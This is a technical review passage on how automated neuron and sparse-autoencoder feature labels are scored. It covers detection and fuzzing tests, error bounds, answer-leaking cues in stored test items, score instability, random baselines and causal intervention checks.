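Labels predict strong activations better than weak ones. Paulo and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each tenth of the activation range and found that it fell as activations got weaker, whichever examples the explainer was given. It fell more steeply for labels based only on the strongest examples. Those labels missed more of the weakly activating passages but were better at rejecting inactive ones, so the overall difference was small. Their median detection accuracy was 0.72, compared with 0.74 for labels based on examples from the whole range.

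A score that covers only the strongest activations overstates how well a label describes a unit's normal behaviour. Paulo and colleagues point out that such a test would not show the advantage of sampling widely. EleutherAI suspects that weak activations are often less related to the concept the feature represents. If so, a poor score on them might be only weak evidence against the label. But Choi and colleagues sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on activations well below a neuron's highest, in passages that its label might not describe.

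### Recent scores

Researchers now often use these tests to compare ways of training sparse autoencoders. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an automated interpretability score stayed between about 0.78 and 0.83 for dictionaries trained on amounts of data that differed by a factor of 100. These scores are close to the 2024 results for Llama features, although the models and tests differ. The dictionary trained on the most data scored lowest, so the score is little help in judging whether the extra training was worthwhile.

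*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a modified autoencoder on eight subject models. The modification separately handles the single direction in which activations vary most. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B took turns as explainer and scorer, so that the results would not depend on a single language model. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen activating passage above a randomly chosen inactive one. For the most important features, the modification raised the average AUROC in five subject models under both role assignments. It lowered the score in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B and raised it slightly in Gemma 2 9B.

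A more elaborate explainer does not necessarily raise these scores. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, an agent matched the detection and fuzzing scores of Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released. Human experts scored lower than both. EleutherAI notes that people don't always write labels with these tests in mind, so the lower scores may not mean that the experts' labels were worse.

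The choice of measure can also change the result when features differ in how often they activate. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports F1 scores for detection and fuzzing, plus a version adjusted for frequency. One reason for the adjustment is that some features were active on more than half of all tokens. If a feature is active on exactly half the examples, a label that fits every example has an F1 score of 0.67. If the feature is active on one example in a thousand, the same label scores 0.002.

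### How far a measured score can be from the true one

A held-out test uses a limited number of examples, so its score is only an estimate. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how large the error can be. They treat labelling a neuron as roughly the reverse of machine learning. Training starts with a fixed concept, such as "cat", and searches for a network whose output matches it, while labelling starts with a fixed neuron and searches for a concept that matches its output. Both searches choose whatever best fits a sample of data, so either can choose something that fits only by chance. Statistical learning theory already has tools for limiting that risk.

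The simplest case treats both the neuron and the concept as yes-or-no functions, and measures the match by accuracy, the share of examples on which they agree. Let n be the number of examples, m the number of labels on the list and δ the accepted risk of error. If the examples are independent random draws, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every label on the list satisfies

|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≤ √( ln(2m/δ) / 2n )

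True accuracy is accuracy over the whole source of the examples. For one label chosen in advance, m = 1 and the formula is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from its expected value. With m labels there are m chances of a misleading result. Limiting each label's risk to δ/m keeps the total risk at most δ.

Suppose a researcher compares the 20,000 words used by CLIP-Dissect on 10,000 images and accepts a 5% risk. Then ln(2 × 20,000 / 0.05) is 13.6, and the margin is √(13.6 / 20,000), or 0.026. The margin for a single label would be 0.014, so searching 20,000 words only about doubles it. The winning word's true accuracy is also at most 0.052 below that of the best word on the list, because the winning word's score can be up to 0.026 too high and the best word's score up to 0.026 too low.

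Testing a finished label on fresh text involves only that label, even though the language model could have written any sentence rather than choosing from a finite list. With 200 passages, as in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, the margin of error at 5% risk is 0.096. A detection score of 0.74 for one feature is therefore compatible with a true accuracy between about 0.64 and 0.84 on the same mixture of passages. If a researcher used those 200 passages to choose the best of 25 labels, the margin would grow to 0.13.

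Other measures can need far more data, because they use only some of the examples. Yan and colleagues simulated a concept that appears in one image in a thousand, and a neuron that counts as active on 5% of images. The table applies their formulas to this case, with 10,000 images and a 5% risk.

| Measure | Images that effectively count | Margin for one label | Margin when searching 20,000 labels |
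|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Share of activating images that show the concept | 500 | 0.061 | 0.12 |
| Share of images with the concept that activate the neuron (the target rate) | 10 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| AUROC | About 10 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

A margin of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives almost no information. To reduce it to 0.05 for the target rate, the researcher would need about 2,700 images of the concept, or about 2.7 million images in total. These are worst-case limits, and actual errors are usually smaller. But when Yan and colleagues drew 1,000 random datasets, they found broadly the same pattern, with much larger errors in the target rate and AUROC for the rare concept than those in the other measures. AUROC did much better on real photographs with the output neurons of an image classifier, probably because those neurons separate their own classes so clearly.

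Accuracy has the smallest margin, but it has the same weakness as coverage. In the simulation, the label's true accuracy is 0.9508, and a label that applied to no examples would score 0.9500. The margin of 0.026 is more than 30 times the difference between these two accuracies.

These results concern only how well a label matches the neuron's activations, not what the neuron does in the network, although Yan and colleagues present them as guarantees of faithfulness.

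### Resampling the examples

A label may also change if the researcher uses a different set of images. Yan and colleagues estimate how often this would happen with the bootstrap, a standard way of imitating new samples. A program draws n images at random, with replacement, from the original set of n, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then labels the neuron using the new set. After doing this 100 times, it collects the most frequent labels until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. For example, if the label was "signage" in 70 runs, "slogan" in 20, "merchandising" in 7 and "poster" in 3, the result would be the set "signage, slogan, merchandising".

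Yan and colleagues applied this to three image networks with two of the older methods that choose from a fixed list.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect: runs won by the top label | CLIP-Dissect: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | Network Dissection: runs won by the top label | Network Dissection: labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67% | 3.1 | 79% | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51% | 5.9 | 91% | 1.3 |
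| ConvNeXt-Base | 54% | 5.6 | 28% | 7.0 |

On average, the most common CLIP-Dissect label came up in only half to two thirds of the runs, so a label from a single run is often one of several that fit about equally well. The bootstrap added only about 30% to CLIP-Dissect's running time in one test, because the program can record the activations once and reuse them. Using it with a language model explainer would require prompting the model again for every sample and deciding when two differently worded labels mean the same thing.

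Stability is not the same as correctness, since a method that labelled every neuron "object" would be perfectly stable. Yan and colleagues therefore also give a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label. It requires the right label to be on the list and to beat every other label's true match by some margin Δ. For accuracy, their formulas limit the probability p that a single run picks the wrong label:

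p ≤ 2m · e^(−nΔ²/2)

With 10,000 images and 20,000 labels, p is at most 0.0006 if Δ is 0.06. If Δ is 0.04, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. Δ will often be smaller than 0.04 when the list of labels contains both "sign" and "signage".

The argument is weaker when it moves from a single run to the whole set. The formula for the final guarantee differs between the paper's main text and its appendix. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, but they all reuse the same original images, so unrepresentative images can make all the runs wrong at once. The sets are useful for showing which labels are competing descriptions of a neuron, but the stated probability should be treated with more caution.

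### Other text and downstream effects

A high score on held-out text is good evidence that a label predicts activations on text of the same kind. The bounds also apply only to text of the same kind, because they assume that test and future examples come from the same source. OpenAI warned that even its high-scoring labels could do very poorly on unfamiliar text, since they only describe a correlation. A label can also predict poorly on familiar text if the test covered mostly strong activations. People using Transluce's labels to investigate Llama found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no connection to the Bible.

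Predicting when a neuron activates also doesn't establish what the activation does. OpenAI defined a test for this that replaces the neuron's real activations with the scorer's predictions and measures how much the model's output changes. The test was expensive, so OpenAI relied mostly on correlation. Huang and colleagues later examined the GPT-2 XL labels to which OpenAI's method assigned the highest confidence, and found high error rates and little or no causal effect for the concepts named.

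A label can also score low even though it describes the feature well. EleutherAI describes a feature in a small Pythia model that activates on a jumble of function words and punctuation marks, in which a language model could find no pattern. The feature makes words such as "she" and "her" more likely to come next. "Promotes female pronouns" describes it clearly, but a scorer using that label in a detection test would have to work out where Pythia was about to write one.

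## What the automated scores measure

A high score is evidence for a label only if the scorer could not have achieved it without the label. Chen (2026) tested this in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* by replacing the language-model scorer with simple rules that ignore both the label and the words of the passages. On a large set of stored tests, several of these rules scored higher than the language models.

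### How the test items give the answer away

Chen used 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen SAE features of GPT-2 small. In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the label. A typical test has 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, which scored all but one of the tests, averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a rule that only counts the marked tokens reached 0.969.

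The rule works because of how the software places the marks:

1. In each activating passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage.
2. It counts all the active tokens in these passages, including the weak ones that step 1 left unmarked, and rounds the average per passage up to a whole number, n.
3. In each inactive passage, it marks n tokens at random positions.

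Suppose every activating passage has three active tokens, with activations of 10, 2 and 1. The cut-off is 3, so the software marks only one. But n is 3, so every inactive passage gets three marks. Anyone who knows n can then answer every question correctly by saying "no" to passages with exactly n marks and "yes" to the rest. In the stored tests, inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

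The rule needs n, which the software calculates from the activations and doesn't show to the scorer. This gives the rule an unfair advantage, so Chen also tried rules that don't use n. One of them, which gives "yes" if a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the same test, scored 0.905. Chen had found this rule after looking at the data, so a fairer test was to apply it unchanged to 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 tests for features of Gemma 2 2B, the rule scored 0.837 and the language models scored 0.794, but that sample is too small to show which is better.

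The positions of the marks can also reveal the answer. The software cuts each active 17-token passage around the feature's strongest activation, so the ninth token is usually the peak and is marked. It also restarts its random number generator before marking each inactive passage, so the marks fall in the same places in these passages, rarely on the ninth token. Answering "yes" when the ninth token is marked gave a score of 0.979.

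Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the scoring software. The reconstruction is probably right, because the same code reproduced the stored order of the passages in all 2,030 tests Chen checked.

Other test sets have similar flaws. The table includes Jev, a commercial model that Chen used as a scorer. Jev chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. The two simulation rows show correlations, and the others show balanced accuracy.

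| Test items | What the rule uses | Rule | Language model or Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing | Number of marks, with n known | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Delphi fuzzing, rebuilt by Chen | A position with a mark in every inactive passage | 0.978 | Not tested |
| Simulation on Neuronpedia's passages | Peak usually on the ninth token | 0.720 | 0.478 (Jev) |
| OpenAI's simulation of GPT-2 XL neurons | Five most activating passages listed first | 0.227 | 0.160 (GPT-4) |

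GPT-4 was never given the order of OpenAI's passages, so the last row shows a weakness in the data, not a mistake by GPT-4. Detection tests use unmarked passages, so a rule that counts marks cannot work on them.

### Whether the scorers use these cues

The language models may have ignored the cues and earned their scores honestly. To find out, Chen gave each inactive passage the marks of an activating passage of the same length. This removes the information in the marks. For any rule that uses only the marks,

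balanced accuracy ≤ ½ · (1 + D)

where D measures how differently the software marks activating and inactive passages. It is 0 if the patterns of marks are equally common in both groups, and 1 if no pattern occurs in both. A score of 0.969 requires a D of at least 0.94. With matched marks, the counting rule fell to 0.499 and the ninth-token rule to 0.494.

Without the cues, the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, from about 0.86, so it evidently did not depend on the number or position of the marks. Gemma 3 27B did slightly better without them. Chen could not rerun Gemini 2.0 Flash because Google had retired it, but the stored results give some reason to suspect that it relied on the cues. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the ninth token had no mark. Those passages may be harder to judge, but the difference for Llama was under four points.

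A rule can score 0.969 on these items without the label, so a score of 0.838 doesn't by itself show that a label is good. But at least one of the scorers seems to have used the label to get its score, which makes Chen's result less damaging than it first appears.

Chen also does not show that published rankings are wrong. Jev ranked 49 features similarly on Neuronpedia's passages and on new ones without the position cue (a rank correlation of 0.73). Removing the mark cues changed the difference between two Gemma 2 9B dictionaries by 0.004, compared with a published difference of 0.03. This evidence is limited, though. Chen's scorer did not reproduce the published order of the two dictionaries even with the original marks. The ranking test also never detected an artificial cue that Chen planted to check it, but the cue hardly changed the ranking, so nobody knows how large a distortion the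 test would miss.

### Scores on passages without the cues

For the repaired test, Chen cut new 64-token passages from web text. Each feature had five passages in which the peak fell at a random position and five passages chosen at random. Jev then predicted the activation of every token, as in simulation. With the real labels, the average correlation over 49 features was 0.331. When each feature was given another feature's label, the average was 0.013. The real label did better than the swapped one for 46 of the 49. A rule that always predicts a peak in the middle scored 0.003.

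This is good evidence that a score can depend on the label. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with 0.194 for real labels and 0.019 for shuffled ones. But both results come from simulation on one set of GPT-2 features, so they don't show how a repaired fuzzing test would turn out across many models.

Part of a simulation score can come from recognising which passages activate the feature, without finding the right tokens. Chen separates the two:

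r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passage averages. The squares of η and η̂ are the shares of the variation in the true and predicted activations that lie between passages. For Jev, the within-passage term was 0.285 and the between-passage term was 0.045, so most of its score came from finding the right tokens within passages. A predictor that gave every token its passage's true average would have scored 0.166.

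Jev scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the new ones. A follow-up with 43 features found that the position cue did not explain the difference. Shortening the passages from 64 tokens to 17 raised the score by 0.084, while centring the peak lowered it by 0.006. Simulation scores from passages of different lengths are therefore hard to compare, even if neither set has a position cue.

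### How much the pipeline changes a score

A flaw that is present in every version of a test won't make the scores vary. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied the opposite problem, scores that change when the feature stays the same. They labelled SAE features of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss open language model, and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

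- the source of the text (general web text from two collections, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the random draw of ten examples from the 100 that activated the feature most
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the label (the original or one of three paraphrases)

They also compared three SAE architectures. Gemini Flash scored all the labels by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether the passages with the highest activations are the ones that show the labelled concept. The table gives the percentage of the variation in scores that they attribute to each source.

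| Model and score | Text | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
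| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

In every row, the four pipeline choices together account for at least 85%, and the choice of text alone accounts for more than the architecture. (Some shares quoted in the paper's main text differ from these by up to nine points, but the conclusion is the same.) If two papers report slightly different scores for two architectures, the difference may therefore come from the text or the examples.

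The shares attributed to text and architecture depend on which options the researchers compared. The texts were very different, Wikipedia and computer code, while all three autoencoders were competent designs. Including a badly trained autoencoder would have raised the architecture's share. Some of the text's effect is also legitimate, since a feature for programming terms should behave differently on code.

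To measure how well individual features keep their scores, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variation between features / (variation between features + variation within features)

An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time, and values below 0.5 count as poor here. Each table cell gives the value for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
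|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Detection was the most stable score overall, though its stability was still poor when the text or the draw changed. Simulation and purity were stable when only the wording changed, but not at all under a new draw. Fuzzing had poor stability throughout. Even a paraphrase could change which features scored well.

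This matters most to researchers who pick the best-labelled features for closer study. For simulation, detection and purity, the top ten features from one draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as two random sets would, or less. Two random sets of ten from about 250 features would share 0.4 features on average. Checking whether the labels are similar doesn't reveal the problem. One Pythia feature received nearly identical labels from all five draws, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

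The instability may not always be this bad. The average simulation score for Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. With 239 features, random differences between examples should largely average out, so the averages should differ by only a few hundredths. It seems more likely that something affected many features at once, such as a difference in the test passages. The printed simulation prompt also specifies one number per passage, although the paper describes predictions for every token. The average fuzzing score for Pythia was only 0.53 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, and a test that hardly works for any feature can't rank features reliably. Paulo and colleagues got much higher fuzzing scores with other models and a different scorer.

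The study is still a strong reason to repeat a test before interpreting small differences, but its exact percentages are less likely to apply to other pipelines.

### Random networks

A score can be stable and depend on the label without showing that the network learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies used the weights from before training. Others used new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and some of these kept the original token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input). Llama 3.1 70B labelled and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

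In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding. This suggests that the random networks scored well because a word such as "papers" normally enters the network as the same list of numbers each time. Random weights scramble the list but don't erase it, so an autoencoder can still find a feature that responds to "papers", as it did in an untrained network.

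The label "papers" would be accurate for that feature, so a high score would be correct. But the score alone would not show that training had taught the network a concept. The researcher would also need to compare it with a score from a random network.

The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p_t · log p_t

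Here p_t is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token t, in the examples that activate it most. H is zero for a feature that responds to a single token. With base-2 logarithms, it is 3 for a feature that responds equally to eight tokens. In the trained networks, H rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In the random networks, it was usually lower and did not rise this way. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still had labels that scored well. The average score does not show this difference, so comparing only features with a high H would probably separate the two kinds of network better.

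Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported that automated scores distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found that random versions of the smallest Pythia model scored relatively low, and that the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as models grew. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language, where they expect most concepts to be rare, so that features which are seldom active tend to match meanings. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare. They allow that autoencoders may learn something extra from trained networks, but argue that average scores may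 fail to show it.

### Random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and made part of the autoencoder random instead. An autoencoder's encoder calculates how active each feature is, and its decoder holds the features' directions. The researchers trained versions with a fixed random encoder, with a fixed random decoder, and with a decoder whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, a second copy of the model used the label to sort 50 activating and 50 inactive passages into those two groups.

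In the headline comparison, the random baselines scored 0.87 and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90, in a single run. The baseline whose directions could move a little came closest, at 0.88. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it sounds, because a detection score depends on when a feature activates, which the encoder determines, and that baseline's encoder was still trained. The baseline with a frozen encoder is the more relevant test, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

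The directions kept "close to the starting point" also had more room to learn than that phrase suggests, because they only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. Let w be a random starting direction and f the direction of a real concept, both of length one and at right angles to each other. The direction 0.8w + 0.6f meets the condition and has a similarity of 0.6 with the concept. A random direction in the 2,304 dimensions of the model's layer would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02 with the concept.

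Korznikov and colleagues compared three runs of full training with three of each baseline. Full training did significantly better at reconstructing the activations in all 30 comparisons, at detecting given concepts with a single feature in 21, and at changing specific facts in the model's output in 20. Their description of the baselines as matching full training on these measures too therefore needs qualifying. They did not run a significance test for the interpretability score.

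Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data is more troubling. They generated activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. Three of four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them the most frequently active ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations well without finding the directions that generated them. The researchers present all their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods and say explicitly that the results are not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

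### Checks on a score

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a label only if

score with the real label > best score of any label-free rule ≥ score with a shuffled label

The stored fuzzing results fail the first comparison because 0.838 is below 0.969. The second comparison has to allow for some noise. In the repaired simulation test, shuffled labels scored 0.013 and the middle-peak rule scored 0.003, but this difference is too small to worry about.

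A test with shuffled labels is easy to run and works for any kind of score. In a detection test with 50 features, for example, Jev had a balanced accuracy of 0.803 with the real labels and 0.504 with shuffled ones. But a result near chance doesn't prove that the items are free of cues. A scorer with the wrong label may answer "no" to everything, and so get a balanced accuracy of 0.5 even if the marks revealed every answer. In that case, only the label-free rules can reveal the cues.

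The table combines Chen's recommendations with those from the other studies.

| Check | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Run label-free rules on the same items | Test items that give away the answer |
| Shuffle the labels between features | Scores that don't depend on the label |
| Mark inactive passages in the same way as activating ones | Rules that use the number or position of marks |
| Cut passages at random positions | Rules that guess where the peak is |
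| Report the correlation within passages | Credit for recognising passages without finding the right tokens |
| Repeat the test with new random examples | Rankings that depend on one draw |
| Run the same pipeline on a random network or autoencoder | Mistaking structure in the text for something training produced |

Newly cut passages often need a special token at the start before a language model processes them. For GPT-2, the median correlation between Chen's activations and Neuronpedia's on the same passages was 0.08 without the token and 0.98 with it.

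Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that repeated draws should have an ICC of at least 0.5 and an overlap between the top features of at least twice the chance level. They also ask researchers to report the text, the method of choosing examples, the number of draws and the explainer's exact version. Meeting these thresholds shows only that the score is repeatable, and the counting rule would produce much the same falsely reassuring score every time.

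*Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026), which Chen cites, scores features without written labels so that the result doesn't depend on an explainer. Such a score could help compare autoencoders, but it can't show whether a particular label is right.

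## Units with known functions and interventions in the network

Most tests of a neuron label have no known correct label to compare it with, so a bad score could be due to the label, the scorer or a neuron that no short phrase describes. Researchers can avoid this problem by building units whose functions they already know, or by generating examples of the labelled concept. They can also test what a neuron does by changing its activation and checking whether the model's output changes as the label implies.

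### Functions built for the test

In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) wrote more than 2,000 small functions and asked language models to work out what each one did. Most of the functions operate on numbers or strings of letters. The 140 "entity" functions are the most like neurons. Each takes a word and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the word relates to a hidden concept, such as road transport. Vicuna-13B, an open language model, computes the number from instructions that name the concept. To check these scores, the researchers asked people to list ten words related to each concept. The words scored 0.85 on average for their own concept and 0.08 for other concepts.

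The explainer received the function's outputs for ten preselected words (two related to the concept and eight not), chose its own words to test, or did both. A fine-tuned copy of Vicuna then read the explainer's description and picked which of three words the function responds to. The table shows the scores for entity functions, where guessing would score about 0.33.

| Explainer | Given words only | Own tests only | Given words, then own tests |
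|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.62 |

Without examples, the explainers struggled to find any word that activated the function. They tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which do not activate a function for arachnids or *The New York Times*. This supports the usual practice of starting from inputs that activate the neuron. Once GPT-4 had two good examples, further tests did not raise its score.

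The grading is fairly lenient. In one run, "car" and "bus" each scored 0.98 on the road transport function and "boat" scored almost zero. GPT-4 described the function as responding to ground transportation vehicles. That is slightly too broad, because "train" scored only 0.13, but the grading would detect this only if a train were one of the wrong answers.

Across all kinds of function, the best agent failed to give an adequate description 48% of the time. This figure is now mainly of historical interest, because it comes from 2023 models and includes many functions on numbers and strings that have little in common with neurons. The entity functions are easier to describe than real neurons in one respect, because each was built from concepts that have names.

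### Pictures generated from the label

The correct label for a neuron in an image classifier's output layer is the name of its class. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) used these known labels in *CoSy* to check their benchmark, which generates pictures from a label and compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. They tested 50 output neurons in each of four classifiers. A picture of the correct class activated the neuron more strongly than a random photograph 98–99% of the time. A picture of a randomly chosen class did so 44–49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

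They then scored labels for 50 hidden neurons in each of six networks by the same probability, the AUC. CLIP-Dissect scored between 0.78 and 0.95, depending on the network. INVERT, which picks the class name that best matches a neuron's activations, scored between 0.73 and 0.96, but it had an advantage because it chooses labels by AUC. MILAN scored between 0.44 and 0.65. In a separate comparison of one network's layers, FALCON also scored close to chance, and all the methods generally did worse in earlier layers.

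MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the image generator, because MILAN's labels included "white areas" and "nothing", which are hard to draw. Kopf and colleagues did not test any prompted language models, though Zaigrajew and colleagues later used the benchmark for LINE.

### Testing the measures themselves

A benchmark can separate correct labels from random ones and still fail to separate them from nearly correct ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for this weakness, using real neurons and simulated ones that match a concept perfectly. They started with a record of which inputs show a neuron's correct concept. In one test, they randomly deleted half of the positive entries to imitate a label that is too narrow. In another, they added about as many false positive entries as there were true ones to imitate a label that is too broad. A measure passed if its score fell by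 more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in every test.

Suppose a neuron activates on 10 of 10,000 images. The correct label applies to exactly those 10, a narrow label to 5 of them, and a broad label to all 10 and 10 others. The correct label scores 1 on every measure in the table. The last two columns give Oikarinen and colleagues' results for real neurons.

| Measure | Narrow label | Broad label | Neurons whose score fell, narrow | Neurons whose score fell, broad |
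|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 24% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 | 99% | 54% |
| AUC as in CoSy | 0.9997 | 0.75 | 53% | 100% |
| F1 score | 0.67 | 0.67 | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 100% |

Only five measures passed: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure that Network Dissection uses. Most failures came from rare concepts. In the simulations, every measure except recall could detect the broad label when a neuron activated on more than 10% of inputs.

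The choice of examples matters as much as the formula. Correlation passed on a random sample of inputs, but when the strongest activations made up half of the sample, it detected the broad label for only 60% of neurons. OpenAI used a similar mix of strong and random examples to score its GPT-2 XL labels, so those scores probably favour broad labels.

The researchers also tested how well each measure ranked correct pairs of neuron and label above incorrect ones, mostly for neurons with known classes. On a scale from about 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking, correlation scored 0.88, F1 and IoU each scored 0.81, and CoSy's AUC scored 0.76. Correlation with the mixed sample scored only 0.66.

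These results point to a basic problem with generated inputs. CoSy counts every ordinary photograph as lacking the labelled concept, although some may show it. A measure sensitive to such missing entries would penalise even a correct label, so benchmarks of this kind use measures that tolerate them and therefore can't detect narrow labels. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision with generated inputs and recall with real data.

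### Errors in GPT-4's most confident labels

Huang and colleagues had already used that combination in 2023 to audit OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. To test for errors of inclusion, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and write a sentence around each one. To test for errors of omission, they searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fitted the label.

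On average, 64% of the words that fitted a label activated its neuron (precision), and 50% of the words that activated a neuron fitted its label (recall). The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired labels with random neurons. The labels were therefore much better than random, but a reader who used them to predict when a neuron would activate would often be wrong.

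Some of the errors followed a pattern. A neuron labelled "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", and the days that failed to activate it did not come after "on". Another neuron, whose label was about small or minor changes, activated about as strongly on words for big changes, such as "drastic" and "major". In most cases where a label left out words that activated the neuron, though, those words were unrelated to the label.

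A label can have a high simulation score despite such errors because OpenAI scored each label on only ten passages, five strongly activating and five random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the mistake would almost never affect the score.

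The recall figure may somewhat understate how good the labels are, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, and labels usually describe strong activations better than weak ones. This low cut-off can't explain the low precision, though, since it makes it easier for a word to count as activating the neuron.

### Replacing a neuron's activation

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information that a label names. Their method, called an interchange intervention, moves an activation from one prompt to another. For a neuron whose label is "years", it works as follows:

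1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

A single neuron rarely has enough influence to change an answer, so the researchers replaced groups of neurons that had similar labels. They tested concepts such as numbers, verbs and places on tasks GPT-2 XL could already do, like converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. For each task, they measured how often the answer changed as predicted across 256 pairs of prompts.

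Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where the labelled neurons did better. Neurons whose activations matched the concept on the test prompts had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the best-matching 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. The comparison favours the matched neurons because they were chosen using the test prompts themselves, but this doesn't explain why neurons chosen by label generally did no better than random ones.

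The researchers found no task on which replacing one neuron changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way. That is only weak evidence against any single label, since hundreds of other neurons may carry the same information. A neuron may also matter in a task they didn't try.

The audit is now dated. It examined labels that an early version of GPT-4 wrote, using a single prompt, for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Researchers have since chosen the best of many candidate labels, moved from neurons to SAE features, and begun to base labels on what a unit does to the output.

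### Labels based on a unit's effect

A neuron's incoming weights determine when it activates. Its outgoing weights form a direction that the neuron adds to the model's internal representation in proportion to its activation. A label based on the text that activates a neuron describes only when the neuron activates, which can be quite different from its effect on the model.

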